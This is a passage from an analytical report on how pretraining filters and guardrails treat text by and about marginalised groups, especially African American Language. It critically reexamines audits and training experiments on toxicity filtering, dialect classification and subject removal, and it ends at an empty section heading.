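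The table gives the percentage of sentences that each system flagged. The first four systems are filters and the last three are guardrails. HateBERT is a classifier trained further on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's blocklist | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
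| Hatebase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

Stranisci and colleagues computed these rates among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The blocklist therefore flagged 76.8 per cent of the sentences about transgender people that any filter flagged, not 76.8 per cent of everything written about transgender people.

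Rates of this kind can make the less affected group look more affected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus has 1,000 sentences about group A and 1,000 about group B. The filters flag 20 of A's sentences, 15 of them because of the blocklist, and 100 of B's, 50 of them because of the blocklist. The blocklist's rate is 75 per cent for A and 50 per cent for B among flagged sentences, but 1.5 per cent for A and 5 per cent for B among all sentences. A reader can't tell which group loses a larger share of its sentences without knowing how many sentences about each group no filter flagged, and the published rates don't include those counts.

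If every sentence in the set had been flagged by at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates would add up to at least 100 per cent. For cisgender mentions, they add up to 77.3 per cent. The calculation presumably includes some sentences that no filter flagged, so the exact denominator is uncertain.

The study concludes that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups. Its figures support this for the blocklist and, mostly, for the guardrails, but Hatebase and Dolma's classifier flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing. Sexual vocabulary, which makes up much of the blocklist, probably explains a good deal of the pattern. Two of the guardrails, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, agreed with the blocklist far more than with any other filter.

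Results for Central America varied most. The blocklist, Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard flagged nearly every sentence, while Hatebase and HateBERT flagged fewer than one in 200. Llama Guard flagged 26.2 per cent of sentences for other regions. Unusual sentences seem a more likely explanation than prejudice against the region, because the blocklist flagged 99.3 per cent of them and it matches words without regard to the nationality beside them. For example, a few pornographic sites that label their videos by nationality could produce such a figure. The study does not examine this possibility, and its margins of error for flag rates treat each sentence as independent even if hundreds come from one site. Until someone checks the sources, the figure is weak evidence about how filters treat ordinary writing on Guatemala or Honduras.

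The filters also differed on Western Europe. Llama Guard flagged only 6.5 per cent of these sentences, but Hatebase flagged 15.1 per cent, about twice its rate for other regions.

### What two readers would keep

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics undergraduates, a man and a woman interning with the research team, to judge 500 of the sentences. For each sentence, they said whether they would remove the document and what harm could follow from keeping or removing it. They would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged and 91.3 per cent of what the guardrails flagged.

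The two readers gave the same answer 85 per cent of the time. That sounds like close agreement, but people who keep nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 72 per cent of the time. This is moderate agreement, and it comes from two people with similar training.

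The team deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, which are likely to be the hard cases, so the 88.5 per cent figure also doesn't estimate how much flagged text in general should be kept. The result does show that the filters flag some text that reasonable readers would keep. Dolma's classifier, for example, flagged a description of how doctors scrape a wart to examine it, and one reader objected that people with warts would lose health information.

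The readers' reasons may be more useful than their totals. They most often defended sentences for containing practical information (76 sentences) or a political viewpoint (54), and most often wanted to remove them for treating sex workers as commodities (41). They also defended 22 sentences for making sex workers visible, including an advertisement for "call girls in Hyderabad". An agency may well have written that advertisement. If so, it makes sex workers visible only as merchandise, and keeping it preserves text about them but nothing they wrote.

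### When the author belongs to the group

Neither audit measures text written by a particular group. Some harm filters affect particular groups of writers directly, because they remove text according to where people posted it. For its Reddit portion, *Dolma* excludes 26,123 forums that Reddit had banned or that carried adult material. The list includes any forum where more than 10 per cent of posts had an adult-content tag. If 11 per cent of a forum's posts were tagged, the other 89 per cent are also removed, whatever they discuss.

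Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) offer closer evidence about authors in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, a study of social media moderation. They searched tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles for cases where the author seemed to use a slur without contempt, such as calling themselves or a friend "queer". They turned these tweets into 109 templates and inserted eight different slurs. Six transgender and non-binary annotators then judged whether the resulting posts were harmful, once assuming that the author belonged to the group the slur names and once assuming that the author did not.

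Five language models judged the same posts. They did worst when the text itself suggested that its author belonged to the group. The large language models' F1 scores on these posts were 0.24 or lower. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged posts that really are harmful, with recall R, the share of harmful posts that the model flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A low F1 score can come from too many false alarms. If 5 of 100 posts are harmful and a model flags 40, including all five, its precision is 12.5 per cent, its recall is 100 per cent and its F1 is 0.22. Dorn and colleagues found that the models tended to raise false alarms. But the test was hard, because the team had picked tweets that another toxicity classifier had already scored as highly toxic. The scores therefore don't measure how often such models misjudge gender-queer writers in general.

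The annotators' task also shows a limit that better training may not remove. The same words can be harmful from an outsider and friendly from a member of the group, and a pretraining filter usually has only the words. Even when Dorn and colleagues told the models who the author was and asked them to reason step by step, the models' verdicts improved only a little.

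## What does an audit of African American Language show?

An auditor can learn more about who wrote a text from its dialect than from the groups it mentions. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used dialect to audit 12 mainly English pretraining corpora. They counted the documents in African American Language (AAL), tested how 16 filters score AAL text, and paid three native speakers to read a sample.

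AAL has its own grammar. "He be driving" means he drives regularly, and speakers can leave out "is", as in "he at home". Many people who use AAL also write in what Deas and colleagues call White Mainstream English, the variety that schools and newspapers treat as standard.

### Counting the documents

The team used the same dialect classifier that Dodge and colleagues used on C4. It divides each text among four demographic labels, and the team counted a document as AAL if that label had the largest share. The table gives the results for six of the corpora they analysed in full.

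| Corpus | Documents labelled AAL | Per cent of corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 3,119,429 | 0.12 |
| RefinedWeb | 1,143,244 | 0.12 |
| C4 without its blocklist | 447,032 | 0.11 |
| C4 | 280,604 | 0.07 |
| RedPajama | 63,189 | 0.007 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 15,907 | 0.0009 |

By these counts, C4's blocklist removed 37 per cent of the AAL documents, close to the 42 per cent that Dodge and colleagues reported. The RedPajama figure looks too low, because RedPajama includes a copy of C4, which alone has more than four times that many AAL documents. The figure can be right only if later filtering removed most of them.

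Deas and colleagues compare these percentages with the share of Americans who speak AAL, which they put at about 10 per cent. AAL's share of C4 is less than a hundredth of that. But a share of speakers is hard to compare with a share of documents, since AAL speakers also write in mainstream English and many English pages come from Britain, India and other countries. Nobody knows what share of English writing on the web is in AAL.

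### How the classifier recognises a dialect

Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, built the classifier from 59.2 million tweets that 2.8 million people in the United States sent in 2013. They matched each tweet's location to census figures for a neighbourhood of typically 600 to 3,000 people. For each user, they averaged the shares of Black, white, Hispanic and Asian residents in the places the user tweeted from. They then trained a model to associate words with each of the four categories.

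The model treats a text as a mixture of the four. The probability that a given word w came from category k is proportional to

p(w | k) × θₖ

where p(w | k) is how often that category's language uses the word, and θₖ is the share of the text that the model currently assigns to the category. The model revises the shares and the word assignments in turn until they settle. A text's AAL score is the final share for the African American category. As *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) explains, a tweet can score high because of where its author lives or because it uses many words exclusive to that category. A web page comes with no such location, so its score has to rest on its words.

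Blodgett and colleagues thought checking the tweets by reading them was impractical, so they looked for features of AAL that linguists had already documented. Of 31 respellings that reflect AAL pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", 30 were at least as common in the African American category as elsewhere. The habitual "be" appeared about 12 times as often in tweets by users the model aligned with that category as in tweets by white-aligned users. This is good evidence that the model finds AAL on Twitter, where people often spell words as they say them.

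The model works less well on web pages, for two reasons. It looks at single words and ignores their order, so it can't detect the missing "is" in "he at home", because all three words are ordinary. It also has no category for text that isn't in any dialect. Blodgett and colleagues ran into this problem when an early version with two categories put Spanish words in the African American one. With four categories, foreign words went mostly to the Asian one. On the web, the model also has to assign computer code to a category, and it gave one file made up largely of hash marks an AAL score of 0.80.

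### What native speakers found

Deas and colleagues recruited three native speakers of AAL who had studied linguistics or computational linguistics. The speakers judged 1,054 texts that the classifier had labelled AAL, taken from C4 with and without its blocklist. The table shows how often they found any identifiable feature of AAL.

| AAL score | Documents in C4 | Texts with AAL features, per cent |
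|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9 |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0 |

The higher the classifier's confidence, the less often the readers agreed with it. Deas and colleagues think it responds to stray words, such as abbreviations in lists of search terms or the names of artists like Lil Wayne. A text containing only a list of rappers' names scored 0.80. A page of only such words will score higher than a page of real AAL, in which most of the words are ordinary English. The readers also found text in other varieties, including a passage in Hawaiian Creole.

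If each band counts in proportion to its size, about 42 per cent of these 60,204 documents, or some 25,000, contain AAL. The readers judged none of the other 220,400 documents in C4's count, which presumably scored below 0.5. A score below 0.5 can still be the highest of four shares. If 42 per cent of those documents also contained AAL, the share of AAL in C4 would fall from 0.07 to about 0.03 per cent.

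The true share could also be higher, because nobody checked the documents that the classifier gave another label. If one in every 1,000 of those contained AAL, C4 would have about 365,000 more AAL documents, which is more than the published count. The published percentages are therefore neither upper nor lower limits.

The conclusion that AAL is scarce is more reliable than any of the figures. The classifier would have to miss more than 100 AAL documents for each one it labels before AAL's share of C4 approached 10 per cent. Differences between corpora are harder to interpret. AAL's share of FineWeb-Edu is less than a hundredth of its share of RefinedWeb, but a filter for educational value would remove track lists and search terms early on, so some of the difference may be text that the classifier mislabelled as AAL.

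### Scarce, and also a caricature

Deas and colleagues distinguish underrepresentation, which concerns the amount of AAL, from misrepresentation, which concerns how closely it resembles the everyday speech of native speakers.

Deas and colleagues first looked for song lyrics. In C4, about 12 per cent of the AAL documents share a run of eight tokens with a large collection of hip hop lyrics, and without the blocklist the figure is nearly 15 per cent. They regard these figures as underestimates because respelled lyrics don't match and no collection is complete. But eight tokens make a short phrase, and some phrases appear in both songs and ordinary writing. Running the same test on pages in mainstream English would show how many matches to expect by chance.

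The readers also judged whether a native speaker was likely to have written each text. They thought this unlikely for 51 per cent of the C4 texts in which they found AAL features, and they judged that no human had written 70 per cent of those. The rest, about 15 per cent of the texts with AAL features, included posts from forums and from companies' social media accounts, one of which told customers to "Ball out by clicking the link". Machine-made text therefore seems to be a bigger problem than imitation by people.

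These judgements are fallible. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, readers thought that 21 per cent of AAL texts by human authors were unnatural or probably not human. But if the judgements of the C4 documents are broadly right, only about a fifth of those that score 0.5 or more contain AAL that a native speaker probably wrote.

Lyrics are a more debatable case. Rappers who grew up speaking AAL are native speakers, and their songs are a real use of it. Deas and colleagues object that lyrics don't reflect how people would talk to a chatbot, but neither does most mainstream English on the web. The better objection is that songs make up a much larger share of the small stock of AAL in training text than of the mainstream English, which is plentiful enough to also include interviews, letters and arguments.

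Finally, the readers rated 28.9 per cent of the AAL texts in C4 as inappropriate for a language model to generate, and 24.5 per cent as reinforcing stereotypes. In the version without the blocklist, both figures were above 40 per cent. The blocklist removes a disproportionate amount of AAL, but it also improves the portrayal of AAL speakers, at least in these readers' judgment.

The stereotype figure is not very reliable, because the readers agreed about stereotyping no more than chance would predict. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.75 for whether a text contained AAL, 0.62 for whether a native speaker wrote it, 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotyping. Deas and colleagues deliberately left the last two terms undefined to get each reader's own view, and they expected disagreement. The kappas for these two questions are also based on few texts, since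 each pair of readers had on average only about 14 in common. The 24.5 per cent is best read as an average of three people's opinions, and three other native speakers might give a very different number.

Another problem with the appropriateness question is that Deas and colleagues treat text a model shouldn't generate as text it shouldn't train on. A model may need to understand language it shouldn't use. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025), a study of Black Americans' preferences, found that participants tended to want mainstream English from models in formal settings and were more interested in AAL in informal ones. Someone who doesn't want a chatbot to answer in AAL may still want it to understand a question asked in AAL.

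### Sixteen filters

To test filters, the team took 235,490 web documents with AAL scores of at least 0.8 and an equal number with equally high scores for the white category. The documents came from RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection. The 16 filters included language identifiers, toxicity classifiers, and quality filters such as those behind DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. Because the filters use different scales, the team converted each score x to

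z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

with the sign set so that a higher value always means a better chance of being kept.

Of the 16 filters, 13 gave the AAL documents a lower average score than those in White Mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions were quality filters built with Wikipedia as the model of good text. This counts somewhat against the common criticism that using Wikipedia as a standard excludes dialect, though Deas and colleagues do not explain the result.

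The test has a serious flaw, because it uses only documents that score 0.8 or more. In C4, native speakers found AAL in fewer than a third of the documents in that range, the lowest share of any score range. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "AAL" documents in the test are track lists, search terms and code, which a good filter should score low.

Suppose, for illustration, that a filter gives real AAL and mainstream English the same average score of 0.2 and gives junk −0.5. If 30 per cent of the AAL set is real and the rest is junk, the set's average is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.29. The filter then seems to penalise AAL by about half a standard deviation, although it scores the two varieties the same.

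The AAL documents were also shorter, with an average length of 510 against 785, and some quality filters favour longer texts. The test of the toxicity filters may also be partly circular, as Dodge and colleagues' test of the blocklist was. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), which used the same dialect classifier, lists among its limitations that the classifier may use words linked to abuse to predict race.

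In a second test, the team ran the filters on text from known sources, which were transcripts of interviews with AAL speakers, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts highest, and 12 scored the tweets above the lyrics. The transcripts are the most reliable AAL in the audit, since linguists recorded the speakers. But this test compares kinds of text, not dialects. To find out whether a filter penalises AAL, an auditor would also need to score interviews on similar subjects with speakers of mainstream English.

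Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources affects AAL's representation more than filtering does, because most filters don't seem to single out natural speech for removal and transcripts of it are rare online. The C4 counts support this, since the blocklist explains little of the shortage there. But C4's other filters also removed text, and the audit didn't follow the same documents from the crawl to the finished corpus, so it can't show how much of the shortage comes from the sources and how much from the filters.

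### Since the audit

Nobody appears to have repeated the audit or published a reply to it. Stranisci and colleagues tested filters on mentions of gender and region but did not test them on dialect. Some members of the original team have built CorpusLens (Vente, Deas and colleagues, 2026), but it is a tool that helps researchers in the humanities and social sciences explore collections of text, not a second audit.

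Better labelling now looks possible. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) asked models to find five grammatical features in 100 excerpts from interviews with AAL speakers, then compared the answers with a linguist's annotations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning mode on, reached an F1 score of 0.91. The specialised classifier that Deas and colleagues had used to count grammatical features in their corpora scored 0.73, although its developers had trained it on the same collection of interviews. Both tools take account of grammar, unlike the dialect classifier.

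Searching for dialect features also has limits. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) notes that such methods find only features scholars have already described, while dialects keep changing. AAL also shares features with other varieties, such as Southern white English. And although 63 of the 100 interview excerpts contained at least one of the five features, AAL is so rare on the web that even a low false-positive rate would produce more false matches than real ones. Suppose 500 pages in a random million contain AAL, and a detector finds 98 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of the other pages. It would flag 490 pages correctly and 9,995 wrongly.

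Native speakers could sort those out. Reading all 10,485 pages at a minute each would take about 175 hours. That would cost just under $4,000 at the $22.50 an hour that Deas and colleagues paid their readers, plus the cost of running the detector. Because the sample is random, the result would also include AAL pages that the old classifier had given another label.

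## Do the exclusions change what a model learns?

An audit can show that a filter removed more of one group's text than another's. Separate evidence is needed to show that the finished model therefore handles that group's language or concerns worse, and that people who use it suffer as a result, though critics often claim both. A filter could discard half the pages in a dialect and still leave enough for a model to learn from, and a model that predicts the dialect's spellings badly could still answer its speakers' questions well. Researchers have to vary a model's training text and test the results to find out whether it has become worse, and they also have to study its users to find out whether it harms anyone.

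### Detoxified models and minority dialects

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tried four ways of making GPT-2 produce less toxic text. One trained the model further on non-toxic comments. The other three steered its output away from toxic language or picked the least toxic of ten attempts. All four worked but had side effects on harmless text. Under one steering method, perplexity (which rises as a model's predictions get worse) increased 2.1-fold on non-toxic tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3-fold on tweets that mentioned minority identities.

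The original GPT-2 had about three times the perplexity on tweets in AAL that it had on white-aligned versions of the same tweets. With another detoxification method at a strong setting, the ratio approached 400. That ratio is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the method's default strength made perplexity almost infinite and the team used a hundredth of that strength for its main comparison. More useful evidence came from paid raters, who compared continuations of 50 tweets in each variety. The detoxified models' continuations lost more quality when the tweet was in AAL, mostly because they changed the subject.

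Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments behind all four methods, in which raters too often marked AAL and mentions of minorities as toxic. A corpus filter built on such labels would have the same fault. But these methods alter a model after pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer removes text before pretraining.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models from scratch on C4 after removing documents that the Perspective classifier scored above a toxicity threshold. The last two columns of the table give the probability that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, again according to Perspective.

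| Threshold | Per cent of C4 kept | After a non-toxic prompt | After a toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 85 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 57 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 22 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

Welbl and colleagues tested methods for reducing toxicity that included filtering, steering and output selection. Human raters agreed that toxicity fell, but the paper also reports that these methods made models worse at predicting text in general, and disproportionately worse on text about and by marginalised groups.

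This is direct evidence that removing toxic text can disadvantage some groups more than others, but how much it does so in practice is harder to judge. The strictest threshold discarded 78 per cent of C4, whereas Dolma's harm classifiers removed about 6 per cent of its web text at the setting its developers chose. The comparison model was also trained on a version of C4 already filtered with the Shutterstock blocklist, so the experiment measures the effect of adding a second filter.

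### Opinions and general ability

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, added text instead of removing it. They continued pretraining GPT-2 and another early model, RoBERTa, on six collections of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles and Reddit posts. They then scored the models on the political compass test, a 62-statement questionnaire with social and economic scales from −10 to 10.

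Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left, and right-leaning text to the right. RoBERTa moved from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale after training on left-leaning Reddit posts, but most shifts were small. On average, Reddit text moved it by 1.60 points on that scale and news by 0.64. These scores are a crude measure of politics because RoBERTa can only fill in a blank, and its "answer" depends on whether it assigns a higher probability to words like "agree" or words like "oppose".

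Feng and colleagues then trained hate-speech detectors from the different versions of RoBERTa. The detectors' overall performance hardly varied, so a developer who checked only that would have missed significant differences in how well they detected hate speech against particular groups.

In the largest of the early studies, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on text filtered in different ways, then fine-tuned each one (trained it further on examples of a task) and tested it. Removing the 9 per cent of C4 that a quality classifier scored lowest raised the average score on question-answering tests by 2.5 per cent. Removing 54 per cent still raised the average by 0.7 per cent but lowered the score on questions about books by 6.7 per cent.

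Removing the most toxic 39 per cent of C4 lowered the average score by 2.7 per cent. It also made the models less likely to produce toxic language and worse at recognising it. Longpre and colleagues note that part of the drop may come from having less text to learn from. The smaller amount of text can't explain the whole drop, because the quality filter removed more text and scores still rose.

They also removed whole sources from another corpus, *The Pile*. The table gives the resulting percentage change in scores on two kinds of question and on average.

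| Source removed | Per cent of text left | Biomedical questions | Academic questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 73 | −4.6 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Books | 93 | 0.0 | −1.6 | −2.7 |
| PubMed, a medical archive | 85 | −5.8 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Academic papers | 87 | −0.9 | +2.2 | +0.2 |
| Social media and conversation | 99 | +0.1 | +3.5 | +0.4 |

Removing academic papers from the training data did not hurt the model's performance on academic questions, but removing Common Crawl hurt it considerably. Longpre and colleagues suggest that web pages and books cover much of the same material. If so, a model may still learn most facts about a community after a filter removes most of that community's own writing, provided other people have recorded those facts elsewhere.

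The bottom row is weaker evidence than it looks. The models scored almost as well when the team removed social media and conversation from the training text, but the tests used exam-like questions, and none measured how well a model follows a chat between friends.

### Removing a subject altogether

More recently, researchers have removed a chosen subject from the training data to see whether the model ends up ignorant of it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, aiming for models that lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Their strong filter dropped every document with two or more terms from a blocklist, or 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main phase of pretraining. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the subject when the team scored each answer separately,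 so that the models couldn't compare the options. Their scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense did not noticeably decline.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical text out of FineWeb-Edu and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest models trained on the filtered data scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Asked everyday health questions, one of them replied that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Scores in the humanities and other sciences held up, though biology scores fell slightly.

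The researchers removed medical text in two ways, by dropping whole documents and by hiding only the medical tokens within them. To compare the methods, they worked out how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as each filtered model. At the largest size, the unfiltered model needed about a thirtieth as much as the model trained without medical documents, and less than one seven-thousandth as much as the model trained without medical tokens. The results differ because a document filter leaves in medical passages from documents that are mostly about something else, and models evidently learn from them.

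Rathi and Radford recall a similar case from GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it on English pages, but the model could still produce some basic French, apparently because English pages sometimes quote French sentences. A model could similarly learn some of a dialect from quotations in novels and news reports, even after a filter had removed most pages written in that dialect.

Filtering also affected how models responded to later training. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline health questions and answer everything else. The model trained on data with whole medical documents removed declined other questions almost as often as health questions. In another test, models trained on filtered text could still separate medical tokens from other tokens but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. If the same happens with text about a group of people, a model might recognise that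 a question concerns Somali immigrants but struggle to distinguish between different topics concerning them. Nobody has shown this, and the filtering in these experiments removed almost all medical text, whereas an ordinary filter removes only part of the text about a group.

O'Brien and colleagues noticed that filtering works reliably for scientific facts but not for toxicity, where filtered models sometimes resist harmful requests less well than unfiltered ones. They suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so a developer can remove it, while a general tendency such as rudeness can arise from almost any text. A dialect seems to fall between the two, because some of its vocabulary may appear on few pages, but much of its grammar arranges ordinary words in unfamiliar ways.

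### How often a model sees a word

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, offer a way to estimate the effect of partial losses. They compare the word frequencies of a corpus with those of a test:

UCE = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

where UCE stands for unigram cross-entropy, Q(w) is the share of the test's words that are w, and P(w) is the share of the corpus's words that are w. The sum runs over every word in the test. The value, in bits, is lower if the corpus often uses the words that the test uses.

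They trained models of 400 million to 3.4 billion parameters on C4, DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and OpenWebText, and found that a lower value went with higher accuracy on all ten tests examined. All four corpora contained nearly all the tests' vocabulary, so the differences came from how often the words appeared. In a more controlled experiment, they selected documents from DCLM to bring its vocabulary closer to that of seven tests, and trained each model on the same number of tokens. Accuracy on those tests rose by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit drop in the value, while average accuracy on four other tests showed no trend.

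An auditor could apply this measure to a particular group's text before and after the corpus is filtered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that words typical of a community make up 10 per cent of its members' messages, and that a filter halves how often those words appear in the corpus. The value for the messages would rise by about 0.1 bits, and at 14 points per bit, a model would lose 1.4 points on a test written in that community's language. The slope may well differ outside DCLM and these seven tests, and counting single words can't detect grammar such as "he at home". Still, the calculation needs no model and would show which filters are worth an expensive experiment.

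### Do the differences survive later training?

Few people use a model straight after pretraining, and the later phases of training, known as post-training, might erase differences that a filter caused.

Fine-tuning doesn't always make up for what the pretraining text left out. Longpre and colleagues trained models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022, then fine-tuned them on examples from the same year as the test. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's score still fell by about 0.4 points on average for each year between the pretraining text and the test. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on Wikipedia text, and the models' knowledge of the filtered-out subject did not improve. Improvement was unlikely because the new text didn't cover that subject.

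Character traits also seem to start early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits appear early in pretraining. It also found that patterns from an unfinished model can steer the post-trained version. Each stage of post-training changed how strongly the traits showed.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) compared early and late training more directly. They had a model write short first-person comments expressing a set of ethical principles, and inserted these into about a tenth of the documents in a corpus. They trained some models on the comments throughout pretraining and others only near its end, then gave all the models identical post-training. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, 3-billion-parameter models trained on them from the start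 chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than those trained on them late. For 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on a fifth as much text, the gap was about 4 points.

The benefit in the dilemmas largely disappeared when the post-training examples used the original answers from standard datasets instead of answers that expressed the same character as the comments. By analogy, a developer who restored AAL to a corpus and then post-trained the model entirely on mainstream English might see little change in the finished chatbot. Late exposure worked at least as well as early exposure for teaching the model to resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers, so a developer can correct some behaviour late.

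The same study includes a filtered model, which was not trained to predict documents rated harmful. These made up 5.5 per cent of the text. The filtered model's ranking of values was similar to the unfiltered model's, and it chose no better in the dilemmas. Adding text therefore changed values more than filtering did. But the harmful documents still appeared in the filtered model's context, so this was a milder intervention than deleting them.

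### A test with matched models

None of these experiments isolates what a filter does to one group. A direct test would start from a filter's candidate pool and identify the discarded pages in, say, AAL, with native speakers checking a sample. The researchers would then train three kinds of model on equal numbers of tokens:

- one on the text the filter keeps
- one on the same text with the discarded AAL pages restored
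- one with an equal amount of other discarded text restored, in case any extra variety helps

They would test every model on AAL and on mainstream English with the same meaning, once after pretraining and again after identical post-training. If E is the percentage of questions a model gets wrong, the effect of the filter on AAL is

(E filtered, AAL − E restored, AAL) − (E filtered, mainstream − E restored, mainstream)

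Suppose the filtered model gets 30 per cent of the AAL questions wrong and the restored model gets 26 per cent wrong. On the mainstream versions, they get 20 and 19 per cent wrong. The filter has then raised the error rate by 4 points on AAL and 1 point on the mainstream versions, so its additional effect on AAL is 3 points.

The main difficulty is that the effect may be very small. C4's blocklist removed about 166,000 documents labelled AAL, or 0.04 per cent of the corpus, by Deas and colleagues' counts. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on a 30 per cent error rate is 2.8 points, so the researchers would need more questions and several training runs with different random settings. An easier first step would be to remove all the AAL they can find. If that barely affects the model, filtering out 40 per cent of it is unlikely to matter much.

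Welbl and colleagues ran part of this test by training matched models and measuring them on dialect. But their filter removed toxic text of every kind, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from losing AAL in particular. Their models also weren't post-trained as assistants.

Most of the other materials exist. For *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) trained six one-billion-parameter models that differ only in their corpus, and their test material includes tweets in AAL and white-aligned English. *Dolma* uses the same tweets to compare models trained with different web-filtering pipelines. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes a collection that would allow a test with less guesswork about dialect. It pairs naturally occurring AAL sentences with mainstream versions, and native speakers have validated it.

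The test should also include questions that require understanding, because perplexity alone would not be enough. Magnusson and colleagues found that one model had a perplexity of 14 on academic papers in one collection and 391,171 on papers in another, and they connect this gap with how the collectors had processed the text. A model may likewise have high perplexity on AAL tweets because of their spelling and emoji.

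### Can scale or retrieval make up for missing text?

Larger models might need less text from each group. Magnusson and colleagues report that more parameters or more training text improved predictions on nearly all of their 546 kinds of English and code. More recently, Gemini 2.5 Flash was good at recognising AAL grammar in a test by De Timmerman and colleagues, even though AAL is scarce in every open corpus that anyone has audited. But Google hasn't published Gemini's corpus, and labelling a few features is easier than following a conversation.

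In Rathi and Radford's results, by contrast, the disadvantage of the filtered models grew with size. Longpre and colleagues likewise found that outdated pretraining text hurt their 1.5-billion-parameter model but had almost no effect on one with 20 million parameters. The two sets of findings are compatible, because a larger model can be better at a dialect than a smaller one and still fall further behind what it would have achieved with the missing text. Someone who wants a usable chatbot will care mostly about the comparison with smaller models, while the shortfall from missing text will matter to someone who wants equal treatment. All these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so these trends may not continue at that scale.

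Retrieval, in which a program looks up documents and adds them to the model's prompt, helps with facts. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They instructed it to make the questions hard for non-experts without the abstract and easy with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts. Retrieval could also make up for pages on a town's history that were left out of the training text, if those pages are still online. It is less likely to help with dialect, because the system has to interpret a question before it can look anything up.

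### From a worse model to a harmed user

Xu and colleagues argue that if a model handles AAL badly, AAL speakers will have to switch to mainstream English to get good service, which is tiring and demeaning. This is plausible, but they tested only the model, not the speakers. Some people switch anyway, and participants in Sandoval and colleagues' study tended to prefer mainstream English from a chatbot in formal settings. Researchers could measure harm by asking AAL speakers to use the filtered and restored models for real tasks, such as disputing a bill, and recording how often they succeed and how often they have to rephrase.

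The hate-speech detectors in Feng and colleagues' experiment come closer to a harm, because a platform using one would protect some groups less well than others. But the team measured the detectors' errors on a dataset, not their effects on people.

Filtering also has benefits, which should be weighed against its harms. Welbl and colleagues' filters made toxic output much less likely, and minorities are often the targets of such text. The same filter could spare someone toxic answers but make the model worse at handling her questions.

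## How much do developers' documents and disclosure laws reveal?

Outside auditors depend heavily on what developers write down. Researchers have proposed standard forms for documenting datasets and models since 2018, and European and Californian law now requires some documentation. Nearly all of these forms focus on what a corpus contains and include only a few questions about what its developers removed.

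### Datasheets, data statements and model cards

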